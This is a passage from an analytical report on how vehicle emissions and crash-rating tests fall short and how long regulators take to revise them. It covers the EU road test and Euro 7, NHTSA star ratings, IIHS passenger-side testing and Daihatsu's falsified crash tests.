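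Some allowance was justified because portable instruments (PEMS) are less accurate than a laboratory. The inquiry reported that they added an average uncertainty of 18.75% and a maximum of about 30%. Even the maximum would justify a factor of only 1.3, or 104 mg/km. The other 64 mg/km of the first-stage allowance was unrelated to measurement and temporarily let carmakers keep selling cars that could not yet meet the limit.

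The Commission had wanted lower factors, near the bottom of the ranges 1.6 to 2.2 for the first stage and 1.2 to 1.6 for the second. Eleven governments, including those of Italy, Spain, France and the United Kingdom, strongly opposed its proposal. According to the inquiry, some of them took a different position in public than in the committee. Most experts who gave evidence thought 2.1 was unnecessarily high, because many cars on sale could already achieve about 1.5.

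However, the weaker test was still much better than none. A Euro 5 car at two to four times its limit emitted 360 to 720 mg/km on the road, so a ceiling of 168 mg/km would cut its emissions by at least half. The carmakers' association, which had resisted PEMS for years, urged the EU in January 2016 to agree the package as soon as possible. A lenient limit may have been needed to win a majority, and it is easier to tighten a number than to introduce a new kind of test. The compromise also required the Commission to review the factor every year, which gave it a regular opportunity to propose a tighter one.

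Critics thought the Commission had no right to make that compromise, because Parliament and the governments had set the limit of 80 mg/km in legislation and the Commission could change the test but not the limit. Parliament's legal affairs committee agreed, and Paris, Brussels and Madrid went to court. In December 2018 the EU's General Court ruled in the cities' favor. The Court of Justice overturned that ruling in January 2022 because the cities had no standing to sue, so it never decided whether the factors were lawful.

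The annual reviews mattered more than the litigation. The Commission cut the final factor to 1.43 before it took effect, and in 2023 adopted a further cut to 1.10, or 88 mg/km. By then the allowance was smaller than the average uncertainty the inquiry had reported for PEMS in 2017.

### Slow instruments or slow politics

The inquiry and many of its witnesses disagreed about why the road test took so long. Carmakers and several governments blamed the technology. Before 2007, portable emissions measurement systems existed only for lorries, and the first versions for cars were inaccurate, partly because they were heavy and hard to fit. Regulators also needed a method that would give comparable results on different roads and days. Former commissioners added that the EU makes decisions by consensus, which is slow even without obstruction.

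The inquiry accepted that these things took time but didn't think they explained the whole delay. It blamed political priorities, lobbying, and pressure from an industry that governments were anxious to protect after the financial crisis of 2008. Janez Potočnik, who had been the environment commissioner, also told the inquiry that the EU had focused on sparing the industry extra burdens. Gieseke and Gerbrandy gave several kinds of evidence:

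- More than half of the working group's members came from the car industry. At three meetings in 2016, with 43 to 47 people present, only one or two represented research institutes or civil society.
- Industry members repeatedly reopened questions that the group had already settled.
- Most governments sent nobody to the working group. Six governments, including France and Spain, which did take part in the group, blocked the first package in committee.
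- The Commission could have taken the dispute to ministers, which would have put pressure on the governments that were obstructing it, but it never did.

The blocked vote and the attendance figures are weaker evidence than the rest. The committee approved the package eight weeks after the blocked vote in March 2015, so that delay accounts for very little of the 13-year lag. The attendance figures come from after the main decisions, and they show who attended but not what the carmakers' representatives achieved.

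Internal letters show that people in government also thought the process was too slow. In January 2013 Denmark's environment minister called the timetable "unacceptable". A month later Potočnik urged the industry commissioner, Antonio Tajani, to avoid further delay. In November 2014 the head of the environment department complained that the Commission would appear to be "remaining passive" in the face of the evidence. His department was responsible for air quality but not for the test, which the industry department oversaw. In the United States the EPA is responsible for both.

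The technical explanation fits the years up to 2010, when the Joint Research Centre was still establishing that PEMS were suitable, better than the years that followed. The group took until 2013 to choose a method that the 2007 regulation had suggested and the research centre had endorsed in 2010. The committee approved the NOx limits just 40 days after the Volkswagen case became public, though work on them had started in February. No new measuring technology appeared in those 40 days, so the committee probably sped up for political reasons.

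The inquiry was also a political body, and Parliament shared responsibility because it had agreed in 2007 to set new emissions limits measured with the old test. But the inquiry's criticism was not partisan, as the committee approved the report by 40 votes to two, with two abstentions.

### Euro 7 and measurement in every car

Unpredictable driving makes a defeat device much harder to design, but experts warned the inquiry that a car might still recognise a road test, for example from the extra exhaust pressure caused by the test equipment or from an open boot. The Commission has therefore required carmakers since May 2016 to declare their emission strategies when they apply for approval, including those used only in special conditions. In its January 2017 guidance, it also tells authorities to run "surprise" tests that vary the standard conditions. The European Parliament's *Recommendation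 following the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* called for random checks on at least 20% of new models each year, along with roadside sensors to screen cars in traffic.

The next standard, Euro 7, began to apply to new types of cars and vans on 29 November 2026 and will apply to all new cars and vans a year later, according to the European Parliament. The Commission had proposed stricter pollution standards in November 2022 (European Parliament, *Euro 7*), but the final law kept the exhaust limits for cars unchanged, at 80 mg/km of NOx for diesels. It focused instead on brakes, tyres and batteries, according to Euronews' *New cars to comply with European law regulating tyres and brakes* (2026).

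Most relevant here, Euro 7 requires every new car with an exhaust to carry a system that tracks its NOx and particle emissions in use (Dornoff and Rodríguez, 2024, *Euro 7*). The car can send the data wirelessly and anonymously, and authorities will use the data to check whether whole vehicle types comply. Euro 7 also extends the period for which a car must meet its limits from five years or 100,000 km to eight years or 160,000 km. For a further two years or 40,000 km, the car's emissions of gaseous pollutants may exceed the limits by up to 20%.

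A car can't run cleaner only during tests if its emissions are measured all the time. But the monitor records emissions only above a threshold of 2.5 times the limit, or 200 mg/km for a diesel. A car that emitted 190 mg/km every day would not trigger a record, although an ordinary road test should catch it. The monitor is also part of the car, so regulators have to make sure that carmakers don't tune it as they once tuned the emission controls.

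## Designing cars for the rated crash: crash ratings

Crash ratings can become less useful in two ways without anyone cheating. First, a rating is meant to show buyers which cars are safer, so it isn't useful when every car does well, whereas a legal limit on emissions is still useful when every car meets it. In the United States, nearly every car now gets four or five stars out of five from the government, so buyers learn little from the stars. Second, the rating covers only a few of the many ways in which cars crash, and carmakers can concentrate on those.

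### From a crash to a star

NHTSA bases its rating on one frontal crash, two side crashes and an assessment of how easily the car rolls over. In the frontal test, which NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program* (2015) describes, the car hits a rigid barrier across its full width at 35 mph. Dummies in the front seats carry sensors, and NHTSA converts their readings into the probability that a person would suffer a serious injury to each part of the body. If the risks to the head, neck, chest and thighs are p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, the chance of at least one serious injury is:

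1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)

If the risks to four parts of the body are 2%, 3%, 4% and 1%, the combined risk is 9.7%. Under the method it adopted in 2008, NHTSA compares this with a baseline risk of 15% and gives five stars to any car below two-thirds of the baseline, or about 10%. This car would get five stars, and so would a car with half the risk to each part of the body, which would have a combined risk of 4.9%.

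NHTSA then combines the weighted results into one overall rating, so a strong result in one crash can make up for a weaker one in another. NHTSA does not distinguish among five-star cars, so none of them can be called the "safest," as its *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issues statement* explains.

The choice of crashes matters even more than the scale. In the frontal test, a heavy vehicle has to absorb more energy than a light one, because both hit a fixed barrier at the same speed. According to some experts cited in GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2005), carmakers had made the fronts of large vehicles stiffer to score well. A stiff front protects the people behind it in the test, but in a collision it can do more damage to a smaller car, which the test doesn't measure. GAO cited a 2003 finding that frontal collisions between a car and a light truck or van killed almost four times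 as many people in the car as in the other vehicle.

### Nearly everyone gets four or five stars

By 2004, star ratings no longer distinguished most cars from one another. That year NHTSA ran 49 frontal and 18 side crash tests, and over 95% of them produced four or five stars. The average ranged from 4.3 stars for rear passengers in side crashes to 4.6 for drivers in frontal crashes.

Cars had improved a lot since testing began, which might explain the high scores. But GAO also found large differences between cars that the star ratings didn't show. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit that car insurers fund, ran a side test using a barrier as tall as the front of an SUV. It gave 27 vehicles its lowest rating, mainly because they had no side airbags. NHTSA had given four or five stars to 21 of those vehicles.

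Two features of the government test explain the difference. Its barrier was about the size and weight of a compact car, so it almost always struck the strong sill at the bottom of the door. The star calculation also left out head injuries, although NHTSA estimated that nearly 60% of the people killed in serious side crashes in 2002 had brain injuries.

NHTSA made the rating harder from model year 2011, after asking for comments in January 2007 and settling the changes in July 2008. The upgrade added a side crash into a pole, small-female dummies and new injury criteria. Carmakers caught up within a few years. *US Side NCAP Rating Trends Since 2011*, a study by the Toyota engineers Buck, Hallman and Ham, found that the average risk score in side crashes improved from 2011 to 2015. By the end of 2015, NHTSA was again concerned that so many cars had four or five stars that the exceptional ones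 were hard to identify.

The most recent figure for the whole distribution of ratings is from September 2019, when 98% of tested vehicles received four or five stars for crash protection (Kulisch, 2019, *Star safety ratings, long helpful to car buyers, now languish*). Six years later, the National Consumers League's *NHTSA Delays Updates to the Five-Star Safety Rating Program* called the rating a "participation trophy".

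Carmakers had an answer to this criticism. Their trade association told NHTSA that it should not force "differentiation for differentiation's sake", arguing that a harder test raises the price of cars and may not make them any safer on the road. This is a reasonable objection to making an existing test stricter just to spread out the scores, which could reward differences too small to benefit any driver. When every car passes a test, the test has often achieved its purpose. About 6% of vehicles had a forward collision warning system that met NHTSA's criteria when the agency began recommending the technology in 2011, and by 2023 the figure was 92%. But the objection doesn't apply to a test of a different crash if there is evidence that people are dying in that crash and that cars differ in how well they protect them, and by 2015 NHTSA had evidence of both.

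### The crash test proposed in 2015

In September 2009 NHTSA published a report on why people who wore seat belts in cars with airbags were still dying in frontal crashes. Around the same time it began to study collisions in which the vehicles meet at an angle or overlap only at one corner. By 2011 its researchers had surveyed real crashes of these kinds and found injuries to the head, chest, thighs and lower legs.

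On 16 December 2015 NHTSA proposed adding an oblique crash to the rating. A barrier weighing almost 2.5 tonnes would hit a stationary car at 56 mph, at an angle of 15 degrees and across 35% of its front. NHTSA had designed the barrier for this test because its existing one did not reproduce what happened when two real vehicles collided. It had also tested popular recent models, including some that did well in the IIHS's corner test, and concluded that many might need further changes to protect people in an oblique crash. The results varied between cars, so the new test would have given buyers new information.

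NHTSA planned to use the test starting in model year 2019, along with more lifelike dummies and a new overall rating. According to *U.S. DOT Brings 5-Star Safety Ratings Into A New Safety Era*, a notice from Global NCAP, the umbrella body for rating programmes, NHTSA also wanted to award half stars, which would have made the scale finer without requiring a new crash test.

None of this happened on time. Mark Rosekind, who ran NHTSA when it made the proposal, told Kulisch that the agency "couldn't quite get it over the finish line" before the government changed in January 2017. The new administration shelved the plan and held a public meeting in 2018 to ask for views again. Carmakers' representatives supported the withdrawal, arguing that the proposals lacked valid test procedures and adequate proof of benefits.

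Technical doubts explain some of the delay. When NHTSA first asked for ideas in 2013, commenters had already questioned whether the new frontal dummy was durable and gave consistent readings. But the 2015 proposal also included tests of how badly a car injures pedestrians, and GAO had reported ten years earlier that the rating programmes in Australia, Europe and Japan ran such tests. American pedestrian deaths rose from 4,901 in 2001 to 7,388 in 2021, while deaths among people in passenger vehicles fell by 18%.

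### Two laws and two postponements

In December 2015, Congress told NHTSA by law to put crash-avoidance information next to the crash ratings on new cars' window stickers. In the infrastructure law of November 2021, Congress ordered the agency to "finalize the proceeding" it had opened in December 2015, and to adopt a ten-year plan for the rating within a year.

NHTSA published a new proposal in March 2022. Its decisions followed in November and December 2024, about two years after the deadline for the plan. The November decision added pedestrian impact tests. The December decision, NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024), added four driver-assistance features: pedestrian automatic braking, lane keeping, blind spot warning and blind spot intervention. NHTSA stated that by adopting these four it had finalised the 2015 proceeding, as the law required. It did not adopt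 the oblique crash test, which shows that an order to finish a proceeding guarantees little about the result.

Both decisions were due to take effect with model year 2026. In April 2025 the main carmakers' association asked for a delay of at least a year, saying that NHTSA had given less than a year's notice and still hadn't published the procedure for the pedestrian tests. In September NHTSA agreed to postpone the changes to model year 2027. It conceded in its *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) that companies would understandably hesitate to redesign cars for an unknown test. But it rejected the idea that most cars should be able to pass from the start, because the rating is supposed to reward cars that exceed the legal minimum.

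NHTSA published the first pedestrian results on 18 September 2026. *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* lists 102 models from ten manufacturers that met the criteria. NHTSA reports each result only as a pass or a fail, so the new test can't distinguish between cars as finely as the star ratings can. Pedestrian protection and driver assistance also don't affect the overall star rating. Cars receive separate credit for them, as the law firm Sidley notes in *NHTSA Delays Implementing Updates to the Five-Star Safety Ratings Program (NCAP)*.

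In August 2026 NHTSA proposed another postponement, which would move its ten-year plan from 2024–2033 to 2026–2035. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026), a rating for crash-avoidance technology would come one year later than planned, and updated crash, pedestrian and overall ratings two years later. NHTSA would also drop two old tests. One checks whether side airbags could injure people sitting in unusual positions, and can require results for up to 30 positions per vehicle. NHTSA found that these results were hard to reproduce and did not correlate with injuries in real crashes. Dropping this test is a sensible way to free up money and staff, and NHTSA now has less of both. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that the agency shrank from 790 employees in 2024 to 554 in January 2026.

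The table compares the main proposals of 2015 with their status in December 2026.

| Proposed in December 2015 | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Oblique frontal crash | Not adopted |
| More lifelike dummies for frontal and side crashes | Not adopted |
| Dummy in the rear seat in the frontal crash | Not adopted |
| Half stars | Not adopted |
| Overall rating that includes crash avoidance and pedestrian protection | Planned, with a further two-year delay proposed |
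| Tests of headlights and rear turn signals | Not adopted |
| Automatic braking in reverse | Proposed again in May 2026 |
| Pedestrian impact tests | In use from model year 2027, pass or fail |
| Pedestrian automatic braking and blind-spot detection | In use from model year 2027, pass or fail |

The window sticker has not changed either. In March 2026, the Transportation Department could give no definite timeline for the rules that Congress ordered in 2015, according to a follow-up to GAO's *Driver Assistance Technologies* (2024).

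### Strong on the driver's side

IIHS, which answers to insurers rather than to Congress, found and fixed a flaw in one of its own tests much faster. Since 2012 it had been crashing cars into a rigid barrier at 40 mph, with only the outer 25% of the front, on the driver's side, hitting the barrier. *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016) describes how its researchers repeated the test on the passenger's side in 2016, using seven small SUVs that had all earned the top rating of "good" on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson did well enough for a "good" rating on the passenger's side. Three were "acceptable", two "marginal" and one, the Toyota RAV4, "poor". IIHS published the results in *Small overlap gap* on 23 June 2016 and said it was considering a passenger-side rating. From model year 2018 it required a good or acceptable result on the passenger's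 side for its highest award, according to Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher*.

Seven cars are too few to estimate how common the problem was, but a further check suggests that cars protected both sides more equally in types of crash that raters somewhere tested on both sides. IIHS also ran two vehicles through an older frontal test, with a larger overlap, on the passenger's side, and both did about as well as on the driver's side. Becky Mueller, the study's lead author, told Just Auto that many models are sold worldwide and undergo that older test on the other side in countries where people drive on the left. No other organisation ran the small-overlap test, so carmakers had no similar reason to make both sides equally strong.

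This was a mild form of tuning a product to a test. The stronger structure did protect drivers, who are in the car on every trip, whereas the front passenger seat is often empty. Mueller partly defended the carmakers' choice, telling Green Car Reports that in the short term "quick fixes" on the driver's side were better than delaying improvements altogether. The rating was accurate for the driver and misled only people who assumed, as a buyer easily might, that a good rating meant equal protection for the front passenger.

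If NHTSA had adopted its oblique crash test as proposed, carmakers could again have reinforced only one side. The agency intended to run the test only on the left, where more real crashes happen, though it was still researching crashes on the right.

### Dummies that represent women poorly

A rating also depends on whose injuries it measures. NHTSA's frontal test has no dummy that represents a woman of average size. The dummy in the driver's seat represents a man of average size, and the one in the front passenger seat represents a very small woman, about 4 feet 11 inches tall. Engineers originally designed the smaller dummy largely by scaling down a male one.

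The first strong evidence that this might matter came in 2011, when Bose, Segui-Gomez and Crandall published an analysis of American crash records from 1998 to 2008 in the *American Journal of Public Health*. They found that belted female drivers had 47% higher odds of severe injury than belted male drivers in comparable crashes. The size of the difference is disputed. In 2021 IIHS attributed much of it to the cars women drive, which are more often small, and the kinds of crashes they have. But it also found that women were more likely to suffer leg injuries in similar crashes, so part of the difference probably comes from how well cars protect women's bodies.

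NHTSA's procedure also puts the small-female dummy in an unusual position, with its seat as far forward as it will go. The agency examined injured front passengers in frontal crashes from 2000 to 2013 and found that this position was the least common, and that most had been sitting in the middle or further back. In 2015 it proposed moving the dummy to the middle and adding another in the rear seat. Research had suggested that the chest may be compressed more in the middle position, so the current procedure may understate the risk.

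In March 2023 GAO reported that crash-test dummies still gave limited information about the risks to women, older people and heavier people, and that NHTSA had no comprehensive plan for closing these gaps. In November 2025 the Transportation Department released the design of a more advanced small-female dummy, the THOR-05F. It will have more sensors and a body shape based on women's anatomy, but it still represents a small woman rather than an average one. A new dummy affects a car's star rating only once NHTSA adopts it for the rating tests, and in August 2026 the agency proposed delaying the updated crash ratings, among other changes, by two years.

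Euro NCAP has acted sooner. *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* describes changes to its 2026 tests that combine computer simulation with new injury criteria, partly to protect older people better. It also describes further steps in 2029 towards equal protection for all occupants.

### How long each flaw has lasted

The next table gives the revision lag for each flaw, again taking September as the start of the model year. For flaws the rater hasn't corrected yet, it gives the time elapsed as of December 2026.

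| Flaw | Type | First public evidence | First cars under the revised test | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most US ratings at four or five stars, before the 2011 upgrade | Saturation | April 2005 | September 2010 | 5.3 |
| The same, after the upgrade | Saturation | December 2015 | None yet | 11.0 so far |
| No oblique crash in the US rating | Gap | September 2009 | None yet | 17.2 so far |
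| No pedestrian impact test in the US rating | Gap | December 2015 at the latest | September 2026 | At least 10.7 |
| IIHS corner crash on the driver's side only | Gap, partly from tuning | June 2016 | September 2017 | 1.2 |
| Women poorly represented in the US frontal crash | Gap | Late 2011 | None yet | About 15 so far |

Crash ratings are saturated when the stars no longer distinguish between cars. This can happen even if the dummy readings are accurate, so saturation is different from a gap or gaming. Its duration is still worth measuring, because only revising the test or the scale can end it.

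Some of the start dates could reasonably be different. The 2009 report prompted the research on oblique crashes, but the analysis of real injuries came in 2011, and counting from then would cut the lag to about 15 years. The pedestrian lag is counted from NHTSA's proposal in December 2015, which came later than the evidence behind it. The IIHS lag would rise to about five years if counted from 2012, when the one-sided test first gave carmakers a reason to reinforce one side.

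The comparison between IIHS and NHTSA also favors IIHS, because IIHS only had to run an existing test on the other side of the car, while NHTSA had to develop a new barrier and a new dummy for its oblique crash. But the half stars needed no new equipment, and NHTSA hasn't adopted those either.

### Falsified crash tests at Daihatsu

In April 2023, after a whistleblower came forward, the Japanese carmaker Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary, disclosed that it had modified cars for the side-impact tests they needed for approval. This was much more serious than reinforcing one side of a car. Engineers had cut a notch in the lining of the front door so that it would be less likely to break and leave a sharp edge, but the cars on sale had no such notch. The following month, Daihatsu admitted that for two hybrid models it had submitted results from one side of the car in place of results from the other.

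In December 2023 an independent committee reported 174 more irregularities, the oldest from 1989. In some tests, a timer rather than the car's crash sensor had set off the airbag. The committee blamed extremely tight development schedules, which left engineers no time to repeat a failed test.

The notch and the timer were gaming, while submitting a result from the wrong side was falsification. Japan responded by punishing Daihatsu and checking its cars. The company suspended all shipments, and the transport ministry inspected it and retested its models. In January 2024, nine months after the first disclosure, the ministry revoked its approval of three small trucks. It also told other manufacturers to examine their records, and in June five, including Toyota and Honda, reported irregularities.

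The Daihatsu case has no revision lag because the crash test itself was not at fault. A penalty came nine months after disclosure, and by then the cheating had gone on for more than 30 years. Repeating the official test would have caught little, because most of the models met the standard when the ministry retested them. Daihatsu had mostly been cheating to save time on cars that could have passed. To discover the cheating, the authorities would have had to watch the original tests closely or hear about them from someone who was there.

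## What shortened and what lengthened the revisions

The vehicle record includes 13 test flaws with dates clear enough to compare. The table lists the ten that led to a revised test, from the shortest lag to the longest, and then the three that have not led to one. Model years again start in September. A dash marks a date that does not apply or is poorly documented.

| Flaw | First public evidence | Adoption | First mandatory use | Full coverage | Lag in years |
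|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS corner crash on the driver's side only | June 2016 | – | September 2017 | – | 1.2 |
| No cold weather in the US emissions test | November 1990 | July 1992 | September 1993 | – | 2.8 |
| Most US crash ratings at four or five stars, before the 2011 upgrade | April 2005 | July 2008 | September 2010 | – | 5.3 |
| European CO2 test open to tuning | April 2012 | 2017 | September 2017 | September 2018 | 5.4 |
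| US fuel economy label, 1984 revision | February 1978 | April 1984 | September 1984 | September 1984 | 6.6 |
| No hard acceleration in the US emissions test | November 1990 | October 1996 | September 1999 | September 2003 | 8.8 |
| Assumed electric share of European plug-in hybrids | 2015 | – | 2025 | – | About 10 |
| No pedestrian impact test in the US rating | December 2015 at the latest | November 2024 | September 2026 | – | At least 10.7 |
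| European NOx test in the laboratory only | About January 2005 | April 2016 | September 2017 | September 2019 | 12.7 |
| US fuel economy label, 2006 revision | 1993 | December 2006 | September 2007 | September 2010 | About 14 |
| Most US crash ratings at four or five stars, after the upgrade | December 2015 | None yet | None yet | None yet | 11.0 so far |
| Women poorly represented in the US frontal crash | Late 2011 | None yet | None yet | None yet | About 15 so far |
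| No oblique crash in the US rating | September 2009 | None yet | None yet | None yet | 17.2 so far |

The procedure for making rules, including public comments and White House review, explains little of the delay here, though people often blame it for slow regulation. In the EPA's two label revisions and its revision for hard acceleration, between 48% and 89% of the lag passed before the agency proposed anything. Atherley (2015), in *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, cites research that American agencies take 500 to 600 days on average to turn a proposal into a final rule. The EPA took 623 days to do this for the emissions test and less than a year for each label. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes Kerwin and Furlong's 1992 study of 150 EPA rules, which found almost no link between White House review and the time a rule took.

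### Two orders from Congress

Congress ordered both the 1996 emissions revision and the 2006 label revision, and the same agency carried them out, so they are the closest thing in the record to a controlled comparison. The label order became law on 8 August 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Automobile and Light Truck Fuel Economy*.

| | Emissions test | Fuel economy label |
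|---|---|---|
| Deadline set by Congress | 18 months | None |
| Law to proposal | 51 months | 6 months |
| Proposal to final rule | 20 months | 11 months |
| Final rule to first mandatory use | 34 months | 8 months |
| New test cycles | Two | None |
| New legal limits | Yes | No |

The EPA took more than four times as long to carry out the order for an emissions rule, which set a deadline, as the order for new labels, which did not. Much of the difference comes from the data and tests the EPA already had. In 1990 it had no large survey of how Americans drove and no test cycle for hard acceleration. By 2005 carmakers were already running US06, SC03 and the cold test for emissions, so the EPA could build the new labels from existing results. The label rule was quick partly because the EPA and the carmakers had already developed the tests and argued over them during the slow work on the emissions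 rule.

Congress also gave a more definite order in 2005. It listed the conditions the EPA had to take into account, whereas in 1990 it let the agency decide whether its tests needed changing. The cold-weather test fits this explanation too. The 1990 amendments also required a carbon monoxide standard at 20 °F, and the EPA adopted one in about 20 months. However, that test was the old city test in a colder room, so the EPA also had less to develop.

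The comparison makes the label rule look faster than it was, because the EPA had been considering a petition since 2002 and was well into the subject when Congress acted. The rule took four and a half years from the petition. The evidence was also much older by then, which is why the label has the longer revision lag. Ready-made tests and a clear order can speed up the last stage of a revision, but they do not make an agency start one.

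### A harder test under the same limit

A regulator that makes a test harder but keeps the same legal limit has in effect tightened the limit. The cars that the EPA tested on the harder US06 test emitted about five times as much carbon monoxide as the law allowed on the old city test.

Congress had ordered the EPA to make the test more realistic but forbidden it to change the numerical limits before model year 2004. The final rule, EPA's *Motor Vehicle Emissions Federal Test Procedure Revisions* (1996), records the dispute that followed. Carmakers argued that the agency could require them to recalibrate their engines but not to add equipment. The Natural Resources Defense Council (an environmental group) and an association of north-eastern states objected that the proposed limits were too lenient. The EPA left the old limits in place and set separate ones for the new test cycles, which it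 then had to justify for each class of vehicle.

None of this applied to the label rule, because a lower figure on the window sticker did not make any car illegal and did not count towards the fuel economy standards.

But crash ratings do not bind carmakers either, and NHTSA is responsible for all three unfinished cases. Without a binding limit, carmakers have less reason to resist a revision, and the authority has less reason to hurry.

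### Who gains from a lenient test

In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, Reynaert and Sallee (2019) studied what happens when carmakers game a test used to enforce a binding target. They used records from a Dutch fuel card company covering about 266,000 drivers, most of them in company cars, who entered their odometer reading whenever they refuelled. They divided the fuel bought for each car by the distance driven to get its real consumption, then compared that with its official figure.

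The gap rose from about 12% for cars released in 1998 to almost 55% for those from 2014. It was fairly stable until the EU announced its CO2 targets in 2007, then grew for every large carmaker. Controlling for the model, the season, annual mileage and the car's age changed the size of the increase but not the pattern. Reynaert and Sallee concluded that about 65% of the improvement in official figures since the policy began was false.

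They then simulated the European car market to estimate the effect on buyers. A false figure harms buyers who would have chosen a different car if they had known the truth. But gaming also spares carmakers the cost of steering customers towards cars they like less, which honest compliance requires. Carmakers pass some of that saving on through lower prices. Over a wide range of assumptions, the price effect was about ten times as large as the harm from bad choices, so buyers gained overall even when they believed the false figures. The target also roughly tripled what one carmaker could gain by gaming while its competitors stayed honest.

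These results come from a calibrated model and count only buyers' private gains and losses. The missing CO2 reductions, valued at $40 a ton, were worth about $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014. Reynaert and Sallee also attribute the rise in the gap to gaming, although other evidence suggests some of the rise came from conditions the test left out.

If they are right, few people have reason to oppose a lenient test when it is used to enforce a binding target. Carmakers and their customers benefit from the leniency, while the harm is spread over everyone affected by the climate. The incentives were probably similar for diesel NOx, since owners saved fuel and urea while people who lived near busy roads breathed the exhaust.

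Without a target, the model gives the opposite result. Carmakers can charge more for a car that looks economical, and buyers lose. That may be one reason so many members of the public wrote to the EPA to support revising the label.

### Time to redesign the cars

Carmakers usually ask for time to redesign their products, and sometimes they have good reason to. The EPA proposed controlling emissions from cars restarted after an hour with the engine off, but dropped the proposal partly because it would have required new hardware. The cheapest option was to insulate the catalytic converter, which might then have needed a new floor pan to fit under the car. A carmaker would have needed at least five years of production to recover the cost, and cleaner engines were due within a few years anyway.

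The EPA gave carmakers almost three years to meet the limits for hard acceleration and air conditioning, although it thought they could do so mostly without new hardware. Some of that time was for building test facilities. The new label rule gave carmakers much less time. The EPA published it six days before 2 January 2007, when they could legally start selling model year 2008 cars.

In the eight completed revisions with a known adoption date, the lead time was always less than three years and less than half of the lag. Redesign after adoption therefore explains less than half of the delay, though redesign can also cause delay before adoption. For example, long before the limits became law, the Commission's 2012 plan for the European road test gave carmakers up to three years of reporting without binding limits.

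### Why agencies miss deadlines

Federal agencies often miss deadlines, as happened with the emissions test. Atherley, writing for the R Street Institute, a think tank, collected the deadlines that Congress set for federal agencies between 1995 and 2014. Agencies met between 46% and 51% of those with usable dates, depending on which kinds of deadline he counted. They met nearly 80% of court-set deadlines.

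A deadline in a law is hard to enforce. Often nobody has legal standing to sue over it, and a judge who hears a case weighs whether the delay was reasonable instead of applying the date. Courts may choose dates that an agency has already said it can meet, which would make court deadlines look more effective than they are.

A court order seems to have prevented further delay in revising the emissions test. The order required the EPA to issue the rule by 15 August 1996. Carmakers asked the agency to wait until it had worked out how the new test equipment would affect fuel economy results, which used the same city test. The EPA replied that the court order did not allow it to wait.

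A law that orders an agency to make a rule has a measurable effect even when no court is involved. In *From Legislation to Regulation*, Yackee and Yackee (2016) matched 390 laws passed between 1947 and 1987 with the rules that the US Department of the Interior issued under them by 1990. Of the 72 laws that ordered the department to make a rule, 63% led to one, compared with 36% of the 318 that only allowed it to. When a law did lead to a proposed rule, the median wait for the proposal was 19 months. Compared with that median, the EPA was very fast with the 2006 label and very slow with the emissions test. In a related analysis of the same department, reported in The Regulatory Review, the median time from law to draft rule was just over a year when the law ordered a rule and many years when it granted broader powers. In *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, Gersen and O'Connell (2008) found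 that deadlines speed agencies up, but only modestly.

However, Atherley cites studies that link deadlines to weaker analysis and more errors in implementation. To meet its 1992 deadline, the EPA would have had to write the new cycle before the driving surveys were complete.

Agencies also sometimes time their decisions to suit the political climate. *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking*, an analysis of more than 11,000 rules from 150 bureaus, found that agencies hurry to finish rules when that climate is favourable and wait when it is not. NHTSA's record fits this pattern, since it issued its two long-delayed decisions on the crash rating in November and December 2024, just before a change of government. But politics may not be the reason, because NHTSA was also two years past a deadline from Congress, and GAO had criticised its missed time frames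 that March.

### Tests and instruments that already existed

Having a replacement ready helped IIHS as well as the EPA, because IIHS only had to run its corner crash test on the other side of the vehicle.

But a more realistic test can also go unused, as the Artemis cycle did when European legislators kept the NEDC for the Euro 5 and 6 limits. Even changes that need no new test, such as adding half stars to NHTSA's ratings or correcting the share of driving that plug-in hybrids are assumed to do on electricity, have been delayed for about a decade.

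A lack of suitable measuring equipment can block a revision, but having the equipment does not ensure that anybody will use it. The EPA could not have run US06 on the belt-driven rollers of the 1970s, so that revision required better equipment. In Europe, though, the first mandatory road tests came almost seven years after the Joint Research Centre found that PEMS was accurate enough for a new rule.

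### Votes and data

A single owner seems to revise a test faster, although NHTSA is a counterexample. IIHS could change its test without asking a legislature, whereas the European road test needed a qualified majority of governments for each of its four packages. NHTSA also runs its own rating, but its leadership and priorities change with each administration, and it has left the oblique crash out for 17 years.

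The length of the lag seems to depend on whether the test's owner can change the test without renegotiating a political agreement. The Commission needed less than five months to amend the WLTP rules in 2018 because it didn't need a new act of Parliament. Revisions that require many votes don't always take long either. The EU replaced its CO2 test 5.4 years after the first ICCT study, though the UN had started work earlier.

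Relying on the industry's data slowed the American emissions rule in small ways. In 1995 the EPA extended its comment period by two months so that carmakers could collect more data, and it considered results that arrived even later. Carmakers ran one series of air-conditioning tests at the wrong humidity and had to retest six of the vehicles. But they had also helped pay for the driving surveys, and without those surveys the EPA would have had little to propose.

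European regulators had independent evidence on both NOx and CO2, yet both revisions took a long time. Who controlled the data seems to have affected how strict a new test was more than when it arrived. The carmakers' results persuaded the EPA to loosen one limit, and the EPA could resist their proposal for another only because it could analyse the test records itself.

### What a scandal speeds up

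Before September 2015, European governments could delay the road test with little political risk, because few voters had heard of it. After the Volkswagen case became public that month, further delay looked like protecting cheats, and governments approved the NOx limits 40 days later.

Eleven governments still opposed a strict limit after the scandal, which had not changed the cars their factories were making or how many votes each government had. They could satisfy the public demand for a new test and protect their carmakers by agreeing quickly on a lenient limit. Few voters could judge whether a conformity factor of 2.1 was too high, though they could easily see whether the EU had adopted a road test.

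A scandal can only speed up a revision that is already under way, as work on the European road test was by 2015. The scandals over false results at Hyundai, Kia and Daihatsu led to no revisions, which was reasonable because the tests themselves had not failed.

### Revising on a schedule

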